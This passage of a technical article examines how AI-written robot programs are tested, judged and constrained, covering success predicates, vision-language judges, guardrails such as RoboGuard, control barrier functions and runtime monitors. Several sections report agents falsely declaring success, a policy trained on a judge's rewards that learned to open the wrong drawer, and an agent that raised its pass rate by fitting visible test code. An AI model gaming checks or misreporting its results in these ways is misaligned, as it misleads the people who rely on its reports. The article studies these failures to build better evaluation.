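| Small model, before training | 25 | 24 | 4 | 12 |
| Small model, after training | 80 | 84 | 44 | 76 |

The simulator predicted the lifting results well and underestimated success at stacking, but it ranked the three sets of programs correctly on both tasks. It can also greatly overestimate success, as it did for the charger and button-pressing programs.

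Lessons from a simulator can help a coding agent program a real robot. Lu and colleagues gave an agent notes from simulated tasks and had it write programs for a two-armed robot whose functions differed from the simulator's. For lifting a soda can, the notes raised success from 13 to 19 out of 20 and cut the amount of text the model had to process by almost 90%. For a drawer task, the agent produced no working program without the notes but succeeded in 11 of 20 trials with them. The notes were only advice, and the agent still had to test its programs on the real robot.

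Some errors can't appear in a simulator. If the simulated desk has no liquids, no test can include a half-full cup, and a program that tips a cup over never causes a spill.

### What the runs cost

Simulation makes it practical to run many tests. In the 60-task LIBERO-PRO test, ASPIRE with Claude Opus 5.5 used 10,555 simulated runs, or about 176 per task. On average, each task cost $10.83 in model use and took 46 minutes. Better feedback takes more time, even in simulation. In CaP-X, a cube-stacking trial took 20 seconds with one attempt and 114 seconds with repeated attempts and written descriptions of the scene.

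A simulator can also return freely to an earlier state. Li and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra's success on the Embodied First Exam benchmark rose from 28% to 53% when it could reset the scene and return to saved states. Saved states let the model retry a difficult step without repeating the earlier ones.

After each run on a real robot, someone has to put the objects back. At two minutes per run, the 300 passes needed to bring the upper limit on the failure rate down to 1% would take ten hours, not counting the resets. Li and colleagues warn that people may also reset only to convenient starting positions, which leaves out the states where a program most needs testing. When GPT-6 Astra learned to solve a Rubik's Cube with a two-armed robot, a person scrambled the cube and reset the scene between attempts. The first attempt ended unsolved after 51 minutes, and the next two succeeded in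 39 and 77 minutes.

Nobody would test a program for a one-off request a hundred times on the real desk. An agent could build a simulated copy of the desk from the camera images and test the program there, but the copy would reproduce any mistakes the vision software had made. If the software labelled the pen holder a cup, the copy would have four cups, and the program would pass despite the error.

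## Deciding whether the robot did what was asked

A test result is only as reliable as the judgment of whether the run passed. If the judge counts a pen holder as a cup, a program meant to put cups in the sink can pass every test even though it puts the pen holder and its pens in the sink each time.

Robot developers mostly use four kinds of judge. A success predicate tests the final state of a simulated world. The model that wrote the program can also write a check for it. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, can look at pictures of the result, and so can a person. Here is how each might judge the cup program:

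| Judge | What it can observe | Likely verdict | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success predicate | Exact positions of simulated objects | Pass, since no cup is on the desk | Tests something other than the instruction |
| Check by the program's author | Whatever the program can read, such as the output of `find` | Pass, since `find` returns no cups | Repeats the program's assumptions |
| Vision-language model | Camera images and the instruction | Pass, unless it notices the pens | Misses small details and contact |
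| The person who asked | The room, and what they wanted | Fail | Slow and expensive |

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) reviews about 150 ways of judging robots and compares them on availability (how early and often they give verdicts, and how few resources they need) and credibility (how much a good score reveals about the task). It finds that credibility falls as availability rises. This tradeoff applies even to a success predicate, which needs almost no resources and reads exact positions. Those positions are available only in a simulator, and the predicate can still test the wrong thing.

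### Predicates that test the wrong thing

Benchmark designers usually confirm that a predicate accepts a scripted demonstration, which shows only that it works for one way of doing the task. In *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for situations the demonstrations never reach. A language model wrote down what each instruction required and, separately, what the predicate's code accepted. Where the two differed, the model built a situation in the simulator that showed the difference and ran the original predicate on it. A second model, which never saw the code, then judged the result from pictures.

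One task was to place an object on a stand. In simplified form, the predicate was:

```python
def success():
    near = horizontal_distance(item, stand) < 0.03
    return near and left_command == "open" and right_command == "open"
```

The success check uses the command sent to each gripper, not whether the fingers have opened, and it ignores height. In the test, a robot held a computer mouse 21 centimetres above the stand and received the command to open its gripper. The check passed at the next simulation step, and the episode ended as a success with the mouse still in the gripper.

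Song and colleagues call a run that passes the test without following the instruction a phantom success. A silent failure is a run that follows the instruction but fails the test, such as picking up two bottles as asked when the test also requires them to be at the centre of the table. They found 61 defects in the tests for 49 of 142 tasks, of which 40 produced phantom successes and 21 produced silent failures. In the RoboCasa365 benchmark, 17 of 18 defects let unfinished work pass, while in RoboDojo 9 of 12 rejected finished work. A success rate can therefore be too high on one benchmark and too low on another. When the researchers repaired the tests and rescored existing runs, up to 9.1% of a system's verdicts changed.

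### What published success rates measure

Chu and colleagues traced nearly a quarter of Claude Code's 413 failed episodes on three benchmarks to a mismatch between the test and the instruction. On LIBERO-PRO, the share was much higher:

| Main cause of the failure | LIBERO-PRO | All three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| The test required something the instruction didn't mention | 42 | 79 |
| The test contradicted the instruction | 17 | 19 |
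| The agent ran out of time or turns on undocumented behaviour, such as doors that close by themselves | 15 | 140 |
| The object or force was beyond the robot's limits | 12 | 75 |
| The agent made an error in seeing, moving or waiting | 18 | 100 |
| Total | 104 | 413 |

The mismatches are in the first two rows, which make up 57% of the failures on LIBERO-PRO. In many of these episodes, the program followed the instruction but the predicate tested something else. One task's instruction was to put the left moka pot on the stove, but the predicate tested the position of the right one. Another task required a mug 100 millimetres wide to fit a slot 55 millimetres wide. In a third, the agent laid a wine bottle along a groove in a rack so that it wouldn't roll, but the predicate required the bottle's base to be inside a 22-millimetre band at the foot of the rack.

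The agent's published success rate on LIBERO-PRO was 87.0% (696 of 800 episodes). Counting all 59 disputed failures as successes would raise it to 94.4%. That is an upper limit, because in seven of them the agent's own final check was too coarse, for example when it wrongly judged a drawer to be shut. The analysis covers only failures, so it can't reveal runs that passed wrongly. Correcting both kinds of error could raise or lower a score, especially on RoboCasa365, where Song and colleagues found mostly phantom successes.

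Comparing two systems on the same benchmark doesn't remove the problem, because a neural network trained on demonstrations can pick up criteria that aren't in the instruction. In the demonstrations that Chu and colleagues replayed, the drawer typically ended 156 millimetres out, past the required 140. A program written from the instruction alone doesn't have that information. Li and colleagues cite an audit of seven benchmarks. Its corrections, some of them to instructions and starting positions, raised one system's success rate on part of LIBERO-PRO from 0.4% to 53.2%, moving it from last place to first.

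A high benchmark score may not show that a robot follows instructions. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested a small network with no component for reading language. It scored at or near the best published results on the original LIBERO benchmark.

### Checks by the program's own author

Outside a benchmark, nobody has written a predicate, so the model often writes its own test. For the desk, it might replace the last line of the program with this:

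```python
if find("cup"):
    say("Some cups are still on the desk.")
else:
    say("The cups are off the desk.")
```

If the camera shows only the desk, this check catches a cup that slipped from the gripper and stayed on the desk, but not one that fell to the floor. It can't catch the mistake with the pens, because it relies on the same label that led the robot to take them to the sink.

Li and colleagues describe an agent that had to build its own success detector while practising on simulated tasks. It tuned the detector on 16 episodes. The detector reported success on 699 later runs, and about 91% of those reports were wrong. The agent stored them as facts and finished with a success rate of 4.6%, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% for two other runs with the same set-up.

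How often an agent wrongly reports success after looking at the final images depends on the model. In *ICLWorld* (2026), GPT-6 Astra declared the task done in 24% of its failed robot runs and gave up in the other 76%, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash declared the task done in 45% of its failed runs. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) uses the term "false report" for any final report that doesn't match the true state of the world.

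An agent can check its work carefully and still wrongly report that it has done what was asked. In one episode that Chu and colleagues describe, the instruction was to put alphabet soup and cream cheese in a basket. The agent mistook a tomato can for the soup, moved it, confirmed that both objects were in the basket, and reported that it was done without checking whether they were the right objects.

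It helps if the agent gathers new evidence before reporting. In a system for flying robots that Li and colleagues cite, the agent wrote small diagnostic programs that moved the simulated camera for a better view or prodded something it suspected. It then falsely declared success 5 times in 60 trials, down from 25.

### How well models judge from images

A separate vision-language model can judge whether the robot succeeded. Because it didn't write the program, it has no earlier mistakes of its own to repeat. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such judges on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources, 12 of which used real robots. About three quarters of the failures happened naturally, and people staged or constructed most of the rest. Each model received the instruction and the recording and answered whether the attempt succeeded.

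The researchers scored the answers by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of successful attempts that the model recognised as successes and the share of failed attempts that it recognised as failures. Guessing would score 0.50. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77, and GPT-4o scored 0.69. The test did not include any of the strongest models of late 2026, so the best available model may now do better.

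The models did well when the answer depended on which object had moved, but badly when it depended on contact. On assembly tasks, such as seating a part in a hole, no model scored above 0.60. In one recording, the gripper never closed on the grapes. They looked held from one camera angle, but two others showed them still on the table, and the model classified the attempt as successful. In another recording, an apple fell on the way to a bowl, but the model's output described it as clearly visible inside the bowl.

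The researchers informally read one model's reasoning and found that it tended to assume success when the evidence was unclear. Measurements that Li and colleagues collected suggest the same tendency. One judge accepted 61 of 101 failed runs. Another was right in 93.3% of 90 checks, and all its errors were false passes.

More effort did little to improve the verdicts. The model's reasoning was longer when its answer was wrong than when it was right, and a majority vote of the three best models scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best model alone. Cropping the video to the part that decides the outcome raised Gemini's score by 2.3 points, correcting 223 verdicts but making 160 correct ones wrong.

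### Training a judge on made-up failures

Robot recordings mostly show successes, which makes it hard to train a specialised model to judge whether a robot did what was asked. Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian*, used successful runs to create examples of failure. They distinguish planning failures, in which the steps are wrong before the robot moves, from execution failures, in which the robot doesn't complete a step.

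The researchers created planning failures by having a language model change one object or destination in a correct plan, or by using simple rules to swap, remove or insert steps. In a simulator, they altered the movement itself, for example by leaving the gripper open or making it miss. They couldn't redo the recordings from real robots, so they either kept the images and changed the instruction, or replaced the final image with the first one to make it look as if nothing had happened. They then trained an existing vision-language model on the resulting 36,000 or so examples, which included successes.

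The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts on real-robot tests.

| Test | Examples | GPT-4o | Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboFail, execution | 153 | 80 | 86 |
| RoboFail, planning | 30 | 67 | 70 |
| UR5-Fail, execution | 140 | 77 | 77 |
| UR5-Fail, planning | 140 | 85 | 89 |
| RoboVQA, execution | 357 | 79 | 85 |

Guardian led by only one example on RoboFail's planning test. The same procedure produced UR5-Fail's planning failures and Guardian's training data, which probably favoured Guardian. On FailBench, which covers only execution failures, Guardian scored 0.63, the same as the model it started from. It did well on the two sources related to its own data and worse than the original model on the rest. Navasardyan and colleagues found that none of the five specialised judges beat the general model it came from.

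Guardian's planning check is still useful for the desk because it compares the plan with a picture before anything moves. It could reject the plan "put the pen holder in the sink" as a wrong-object error. But the cup program's plan would be "put cup_4 in the sink", and the judge would have to work out from the picture that `cup_4` holds pens.

### What a "pass" from a 77% judge is worth

Suppose a judge is right 77% of the time about successes and equally often about failures, and a program succeeds in one run out of five. In 1,000 runs, the verdicts would be:

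| | Judge says "passed" | Judge says "failed" |
|---|---|---|
| 200 runs that succeeded | 154 | 46 |
| 800 runs that failed | 184 | 616 |

The judge passes 338 runs, but only 154 (46%) succeeded. The program fails so often that the 184 failures passed by mistake outnumber the successes. If the program succeeded in four runs out of five, 93% of the passes would be correct. A pass from such a judge is therefore least reliable at the start of development, when it is most important for an agent to identify which attempt worked.

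If a judge is biased towards reporting success, a smaller share of its passes will be correct, even at the same balanced accuracy. A judge that recognises 90% of successes and 64% of failures also has a balanced accuracy of 0.77, but only 38% of its passes would be correct in this example.

The judge would also report a success rate of 33.8% instead of 20%. Someone who knows its error rates can correct that figure:

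true rate = (reported rate − false-pass rate) / (share of successes recognised − false-pass rate)

If a judge passes 77% of successful runs and 23% of failed ones, and it passes 338 of 1,000 runs overall, the estimated true success rate is (0.338 − 0.23) / (0.77 − 0.23) = 0.20, or 20%. This corrects the average but can't identify which of the 338 runs were real successes. It also requires error rates measured on similar tasks, and Wan and colleagues note that researchers report a judge's errors far less often than the success rates it produces.

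### People as judges

Wan and colleagues treat human judgment as the most direct reference for what a task is meant to achieve, and the labels in FailBench come largely from people. But people disagree with each other. In a study that Li and colleagues cite, three users reviewed 30 simulated tasks that a model had generated, and passed 80%, 63% and 41% of them.

It also matters which person judges. Someone hired to label videos knows only the instruction the model was given, and might mark a clean desk as a success without checking where the pens went. The person who made the request knows they wanted to keep the pens, but may be in another room and is unlikely to review 50 test runs of a small task. In practice, a few human verdicts are most useful for measuring how often an automated judge is wrong.

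### Revising until the judge is satisfied

A judge's mistakes become more serious when a model revises its work to get a better verdict. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a robot arm controlled by a neural network rather than a written program. The network was trained to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, with rewards from Robometer, a vision-language model that estimates from video frames whether a task succeeded. The table shows the percentage of simulated runs with each outcome.

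| Training | Opened the middle drawer | Failed and opened the upper drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 17.2 | 14.1 |
| Rewarded by Robometer | 27.4 | 25.0 |
| Rewarded by the simulator's exact record | 31.1 | 15.7 |

Training against Robometer increased success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points. On a real robot, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after this training. The rate was 10.0% after training on the exact record.

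Neither of the usual safeguards would have revealed the problem with wrong drawers. The success rate went up, and Robometer was good at telling successes from failures overall. Given a random success and a random failure, it scored the success higher about 85% of the time. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, that fell to 54%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The overall figure was high because most other failures achieved little and scored low. Opening the wrong drawer also counted as an improvement over those failures, because training favours any behaviour that scores higher than the one it replaces.

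The same arithmetic applies if a coding agent keeps writing programs until a judge passes one. Here is an invented case for the desk:

| What the program does | Share of programs written | Chance that the judge passes it | Share of programs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves only the drinking cups | 10% | 90% | 41% |
| Moves the pens as well | 10% | 90% | 41% |
| Leaves cups on the desk | 80% | 5% | 18% |

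This judge accepts 90% of the correct programs and rejects 86% of the incorrect ones, so it would look good in a test. Keeping only the programs it accepts quadruples the share that are correct, but it also quadruples the share that put the pens in the sink.

Li and colleagues say nobody has yet measured this effect systematically for written programs, but they describe a study that comes close. An agent learned skills for 16 simulated tasks whose tests disagreed with their instructions. One version of the agent could read the tests' code, and the other was told only whether each run passed. The first passed in 51.6% of later runs and the second in 27.8%. When the researchers rewrote the tests to match the instructions and rescored the same runs, the rates were 45.0% and 47.2%, so the first version's whole advantage had come from fitting the original tests.

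Hiding the test's code therefore helps, but an agent that sees only a judge's verdicts can still drift towards failures the judge misses. Wan and colleagues suggest keeping some judges out of the revision process and comparing the gains. If a program's pass rate rises from 40% to 80% according to the judge that guided the revisions, but only from 40% to 50% according to the held-out judges, the held-out judges confirm a quarter of the gain. As with models that review code, this works only if the judges have different weaknesses.

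### Which side effects should count

A success predicate for the desk could be a single line:

```python
def success():
    return not any(is_on(cup, desk) for cup in cups)
```

The success check returns true even if the robot has spilled the coffee over the laptop or left the cups in pieces on the floor. Wan and colleagues report that, across benchmarks with separate safety checks, systems that complete more tasks are not safer.

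One response is to have a model look for bad behaviour that nobody listed. In *Task Success is not Enough* (2024), a vision-language model watches a video of a robot running a Code as Policies program and describes anything undesirable. The program's author revises the code in response, and the process repeats until the critic finds no more problems. Such a critic might well object to the robot carrying coffee over a laptop. But the critic can be wrong, and the revisions could end up satisfying it without fixing the behaviour. The video should preferably come from a simulator, because a real robot may already have spilled the coffee by the time the critic reviews the video.

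Another response is to hide changes to objects that the instruction doesn't name. Luo and colleagues redrew the video frames with those objects back in their starting positions before Robometer scored the frames. Success then rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. Redrawing the frames removes the reward for opening the wrong drawer but adds no penalty, so a run that opened both drawers could still get full marks.

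Adding conditions to the test can also cause silent failures. Song and colleagues found such failures when they repaired predicates, so they removed every condition that the instruction didn't mention. In the desk example, that rule would also remove "no coffee on the laptop". The requirement that the drawer open 140 millimetres was unstated too, but hardly anyone who asks for an open drawer would reject one that opened 130 millimetres, while nearly everyone would reject the spill. A designer can find out which unstated conditions matter by showing people the finished scene and asking whether they would accept it.

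Nearly everyone will agree that the robot shouldn't break cups or get electronics wet, so a benchmark designer or robot maker can reasonably check for both in every test. People will disagree about a moved pen holder, or about what to do with a half-full coffee that someone may have finished with, so the person who made the request has to decide those cases. A single pass or fail hides that decision. It would be more useful to list the effects on the desk separately: all drinking cups gone, one other object moved, spills unknown because the camera couldn't see the keyboard.

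## Limits enforced while the robot moves

A judge can report spilled coffee only after the spill. To prevent the spill, a robot needs software between the program and the motors that enforces a few fixed limits. This software checks what the robot is about to do, so it works the same way whether the commands come from a good program, a bad program or a person with a joystick.

*Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) distinguishes three mechanisms by when they act. The last column shows how each applies to the desk.

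| Mechanism | When it acts | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validator | Before the robot uses a plan | Accepts or rejects the plan | Rejects a plan that carries coffee over the laptop |
| Filter | As each command goes to the motors | Changes an unsafe command | Slows the gripper near the laptop |
| Runtime monitor | During the movement | Hands control to a fallback | Sets the cup down if it starts to tip |

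### A validator for a simple world

Samani and Atkeson illustrate the value of a validator with a 2023 study of Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging blocks into a given pattern. GPT-4 wrote valid plans for 40 of 100 problems. The validator, an ordinary program containing the puzzle's rules, then checked each plan and returned the mistakes for GPT-4 to correct, which raised the number of valid plans to 88. A robot that ran only approved plans would have run no invalid ones and left 12 problems unsolved.

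In another set-up, GPT-4 checked the plans itself. Of 100 plans, 45 were invalid, and GPT-4 accepted 38 of those while rejecting one valid plan. The robot would have received 92 plans, 41% of them invalid, compared with 45% without the check. A newer model would probably be a better checker, but the validator's reliability depends on complete and exact rules rather than on any model. Such rules exist for Blocksworld but not for a real desk.

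### From a general rule to a rule for one desk

A designer can write a single rule, such as "keep liquids away from electronics", for every task, but a validator must be given the objects and function calls the rule covers, and these change with the scene. In GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, the roboticist George Pappas notes that pouring hot water into a mug is fine but pouring it onto a hand is harmful.

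*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, which uses a language model to apply general rules to a particular scene. The designer supplies the rules in ordinary language, along with a list of the robot's functions. As the robot works, it keeps a map of the places and objects it has found. The model takes the rules one at a time, reasons about what each means for the objects on the map, and writes the result in temporal logic. It never receives the user's request, so a badly worded request can't distort the rules.

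Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard on a wheeled robot that drove around buildings. For the desk, the steps might look like this:

| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| General rule | Keep liquids away from electronics |
| Facts on the map | `cup_3` holds coffee, and the laptop lies between the desk and the sink |
| Rule for this scene | G ¬`place(cup_3, sink)` |

The symbol ¬ means "not", so the last row forbids the robot from ever calling `place` with the coffee and the sink. Ordinary software then checks the plan one call at a time. It allows the calls for the two empty cups, but the call for `cup_3` breaks the rule, so RoboGuard replaces the plan with one that satisfies the rules. If someone later puts a tablet on the desk and the robot adds it to the map, the model writes new rules and the software checks the plan again.

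Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the guard's output plan satisfies the rules the model wrote, whatever plan it is given. They add that safety still depends on an accurate map and on whether those rules match what the designer meant. The guard could also block harmless tasks, but it blocked none of the ten in their tests.

The rule for the desk forbids taking the coffee to the sink, even by a safe route, because the robot's functions give the program no control over the route. A filter can be more precise because it acts on the movement itself.

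### How a control barrier function works

A control barrier function is a formula for how much room the robot has left before it breaks a limit. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, call this margin *h*. It is positive when the robot is inside the limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. If the gripper has to stay 0.10 metres from the laptop and its current distance is *d*, then:

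*h* = *d* − 0.10

A filter could wait until *h* reaches zero and then stop the arm, but by then the arm may be moving too fast to stop in time. It could instead forbid *h* ever to shrink, but then an arm that had once backed away from the laptop could never come closer again. A control barrier function allows *h* to shrink, but no faster than a constant γ times *h*:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −γ*h*

The left side is the rate at which the margin changes. Suppose γ is 2 per second and the gripper is 0.15 metres from the laptop. The margin is 0.05 metres, so it may shrink by at most 2 × 0.05 = 0.10 metres per second. The laptop isn't moving, so this is also the fastest the gripper may approach it. The limit tightens as the gripper gets closer:

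| Distance (m) | Margin *h* (m) | Fastest approach (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.09 | −0.01 | Must back away at 0.02 or more |

If the gripper starts at 0.15 metres and always approaches as fast as the rule allows, the margin after *t* seconds is 0.05*e*^(−2*t*). The margin is about 7 millimetres after one second and 1 millimetre after two, and it keeps shrinking without ever reaching zero. The last row of the table covers a gripper that a bump or a measurement error has put past the limit. The same rule brings it back.

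For movement straight towards the laptop, the whole filter takes three lines:

```python
def limit(speed, distance):     # speed towards the laptop, in m/s
    h = distance - 0.10
    return min(speed, 2 * h)
```

When the arm can move in several directions, the filter selects the permitted command closest to the one the program gave. If the program commands 0.30 m/s towards the laptop and 0.20 m/s sideways when the arm is 0.15 metres from the laptop, the filter reduces the speed towards the laptop to 0.10 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. A command that already obeys the rule passes through unchanged.

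This simple version assumes that the arm can change speed instantly. At 0.60 metres from the laptop, the margin is 0.50 metres and the rule permits 1 m/s. An arm that can slow by only 0.5 m/s each second needs 1 metre to stop from that speed, so it would cross the limit even under full braking. Ames and colleagues account for limited braking by redefining *h* as the smallest margin the robot would reach if it began an emergency manoeuvre now.

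### Keeping the coffee from passing over the laptop

The distance rule protects the laptop from the gripper but not from dripping coffee. A cup 0.30 metres above the keyboard easily satisfies the rule but can still drip onto the keys. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a filter built for almost exactly this case.

The system makes a labelled 3D map of the scene from depth-camera images. It then queries GPT-4o about the object in the gripper and each object on the map. For a cup of water and a laptop, GPT-4o returns three instructions: the cup must not be above the laptop, the robot should take extra care near the laptop, and the cup must stay upright. The software extends the laptop's shape upwards beyond the arm's reach and treats the whole column as forbidden. To make the robot take extra care, it requires *h* to shrink more slowly near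 the laptop. It treats keeping the cup upright as only a strong preference, because a strict rule could leave the arm with no permitted command.

A person steered a real arm by remote control, and the researchers recorded how often the arm broke a constraint. The table shows some of the results as the average percentage of time steps in which it did so.

| Objects in the scene | Object held | No filter | Collision filter | Filter with GPT-4o's rules |
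|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop and books | Cup of water | 59 | 42 | 0 |
| Laptop and books | Lit candle | 65 | 51 | 0 |
| Books | Cup of water | 70 | 65 | 0 |
| Books | Dry sponge | 11 | 0 | 0 |

The collision filter is enough when the robot carries a dry sponge, which can pass over a book without harming it. When the robot carries water or a flame, the filter misses most of the violations because they happen without a collision.

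The zeros show that the filter enforced its rules, but not that the rules were right, because the scoring used those same rules. Brunke and colleagues tested that separately on more than 50 constraints with known answers. When they asked GPT-4o about one relationship at a time, it found 99% of the correct constraints, but only 60% of the constraints it listed were correct. They had adjusted the prompt until it did well on this data, so results in an unfamiliar kitchen may be worse. Most of the errors were unnecessary constraints, which are safer than missing ones because the robot takes a detour instead of possibly ruining a laptop.

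With this filter, the cup program would no longer carry coffee over the laptop, but it might not finish. `place` moves the arm in a straight line, and the forbidden column is in the way. The filter corrects movements one at a time and doesn't plan a route around the column. It removes the part of a command that leads into the column, and if the arm is heading straight for it, that is the whole command. The arm would then hover at the edge, holding the coffee, until the program stopped or someone intervened.

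It also protects only what its model of the world contains. If the vision software misses the laptop, there is no column above it. If the measured position is off by 0.04 metres, a limit of 0.10 metres may leave only 0.06. A wider margin can allow for measurement errors, but not for an object missing from the model. Brunke and colleagues also assumed that nothing in the scene moved except what the robot was handling, a poor assumption for a desk where someone is working.

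### When to switch to a fallback

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 fighter jet lost consciousness during a hard turn, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A runtime monitor detected that it was about to hit the ground, levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the desert. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) begins with this case. The monitor needed only the aircraft's path and a manoeuvre that would save it, so it could work without detecting that the pilot was unconscious.

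A monitor has to act before the robot breaks a limit, while there is still time to prevent it. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't crashed yet but can no longer avoid crashing. One solution is to keep simulating the fallback from the robot's current state and switch to it while it would still keep the robot within the limit. An arm moving at 0.4 m/s that can decelerate at 1 m/s² needs 0.08 metres to stop. To stay 0.10 metres from the laptop, it has to start braking at least 0.18 metres away, or earlier if the monitor takes time to react. The simulation has to be accurate, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee no longer holds when the real machine differs much from the model.

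The fallback must also be safe, and stopping isn't always safe. An aeroplane can't stop in the air, so its fallback may be to fly in a circle. According to Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, cutting the power usually makes a fixed arm safe but makes a humanoid robot fall over. ISO, the international standards body, is drafting separate safety requirements for industrial robots that need active control to keep their balance.

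Even a fixed arm can do harm by stopping. If it halts abruptly, coffee may slosh over the rim, and if it stops with the cup already tilted above the laptop, the coffee keeps pouring. It would be better to turn the cup upright and move it back the way it came. If the cup were empty, the arm could stop immediately. The designer therefore has to choose fallbacks for particular situations, and the monitor has to detect which situation the robot is in.

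### When the world breaks an assumption

Switching to a fallback leaves the job unfinished, and resuming the old plan may be wrong if the world has changed. In *INPROVF*, Meng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied how a robot can continue after such a change. Their robots use controllers that software derives from a specification in temporal logic. The specification has the form "if the world behaves as assumed, the robot will follow these rules and reach these goals". If an assumption is false, the controller no longer guarantees that the robot will follow the rules or reach the goals.

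In one case, a robot carries a cup between a loading table and an assembly table. The controller assumes that the cup can become full or empty only while it stands on a table, and one rule forbids bringing an empty cup into the assembly area. The cup then becomes empty while the robot is carrying it there. Continuing would break the rule, but the robot has no skill for turning back halfway.

INPROVF repairs the controller in a loop:

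1. A language model describes the map and the controller's behaviour in ordinary words.
2. The model proposes new skills, such as driving back to the loading area with the cup.
3. A solver drops the false assumption, adds the new skills and checks whether the robot can still follow every rule and reach every goal.
4. If it can't, software reports which rule or goal is the problem, and the model tries again, up to five times.

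The solver rejected one set of proposed skills that would have sent the robot into an area with a cone in it, and another that left the robot unable to return the empty cup to the loading table. In a successful repair, the robot drives back, puts the cup on the loading table and waits for someone to refill it.

Meng and colleagues tested 12 broken assumptions, including a faulty folding table in a laundry and a patient who arrived unexpectedly in an emergency room. They ran each three times with OpenAI's o1-preview model.

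| Version | Successful repairs |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 35 of 36 |
| Without the solver's feedback | 26 of 36 |
| Without descriptions in ordinary words | 20 of 36 |

The version without feedback could also retry, so extra attempts alone don't explain the benefit of feedback. An older method that used only logic took 144 seconds on average in the smallest setting, compared with 92 for INPROVF, and didn't finish within 50 minutes in the larger ones. Twelve cases is a small sample, though, and Meng and colleagues note that the two methods ran on different hardware.

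Because the repair takes a minute and a half, a filter or monitor still has to keep the robot safe in the meantime, ideally while keeping the cup upright. The method also works only if someone has written down the program's assumptions. The cup program assumes that nobody touches the cups between `find` and `pick`, but the code doesn't state this. If the person refills an empty cup while the arm is at the sink, nothing detects that the plan has become unsafe.

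### Safe robots that do the wrong thing

Ames and colleagues use a distinction that the computer scientist Leslie Lamport introduced in 1977 between safety, which means that bad things don't happen, and liveness, which means that good things eventually do. A robot that never moved would keep its distance from the laptop, spill nothing and satisfy every filter described here, but it would not clear the cups from the desk.

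The mistake with the pens is harder to notice because the robot appears to be working properly. It grips the pen holder gently, keeps it level, slows down near the laptop and lowers it into the sink. A filter finds nothing to correct, and a monitor doesn't take over. RoboGuard's rule for the desk forbids only the call for `cup_3`, so it allows `place(cup_4, sink)`. A designer could add a general rule that the robot may move only what the person asked it to move, but a model that never receives the request can't identify those objects.
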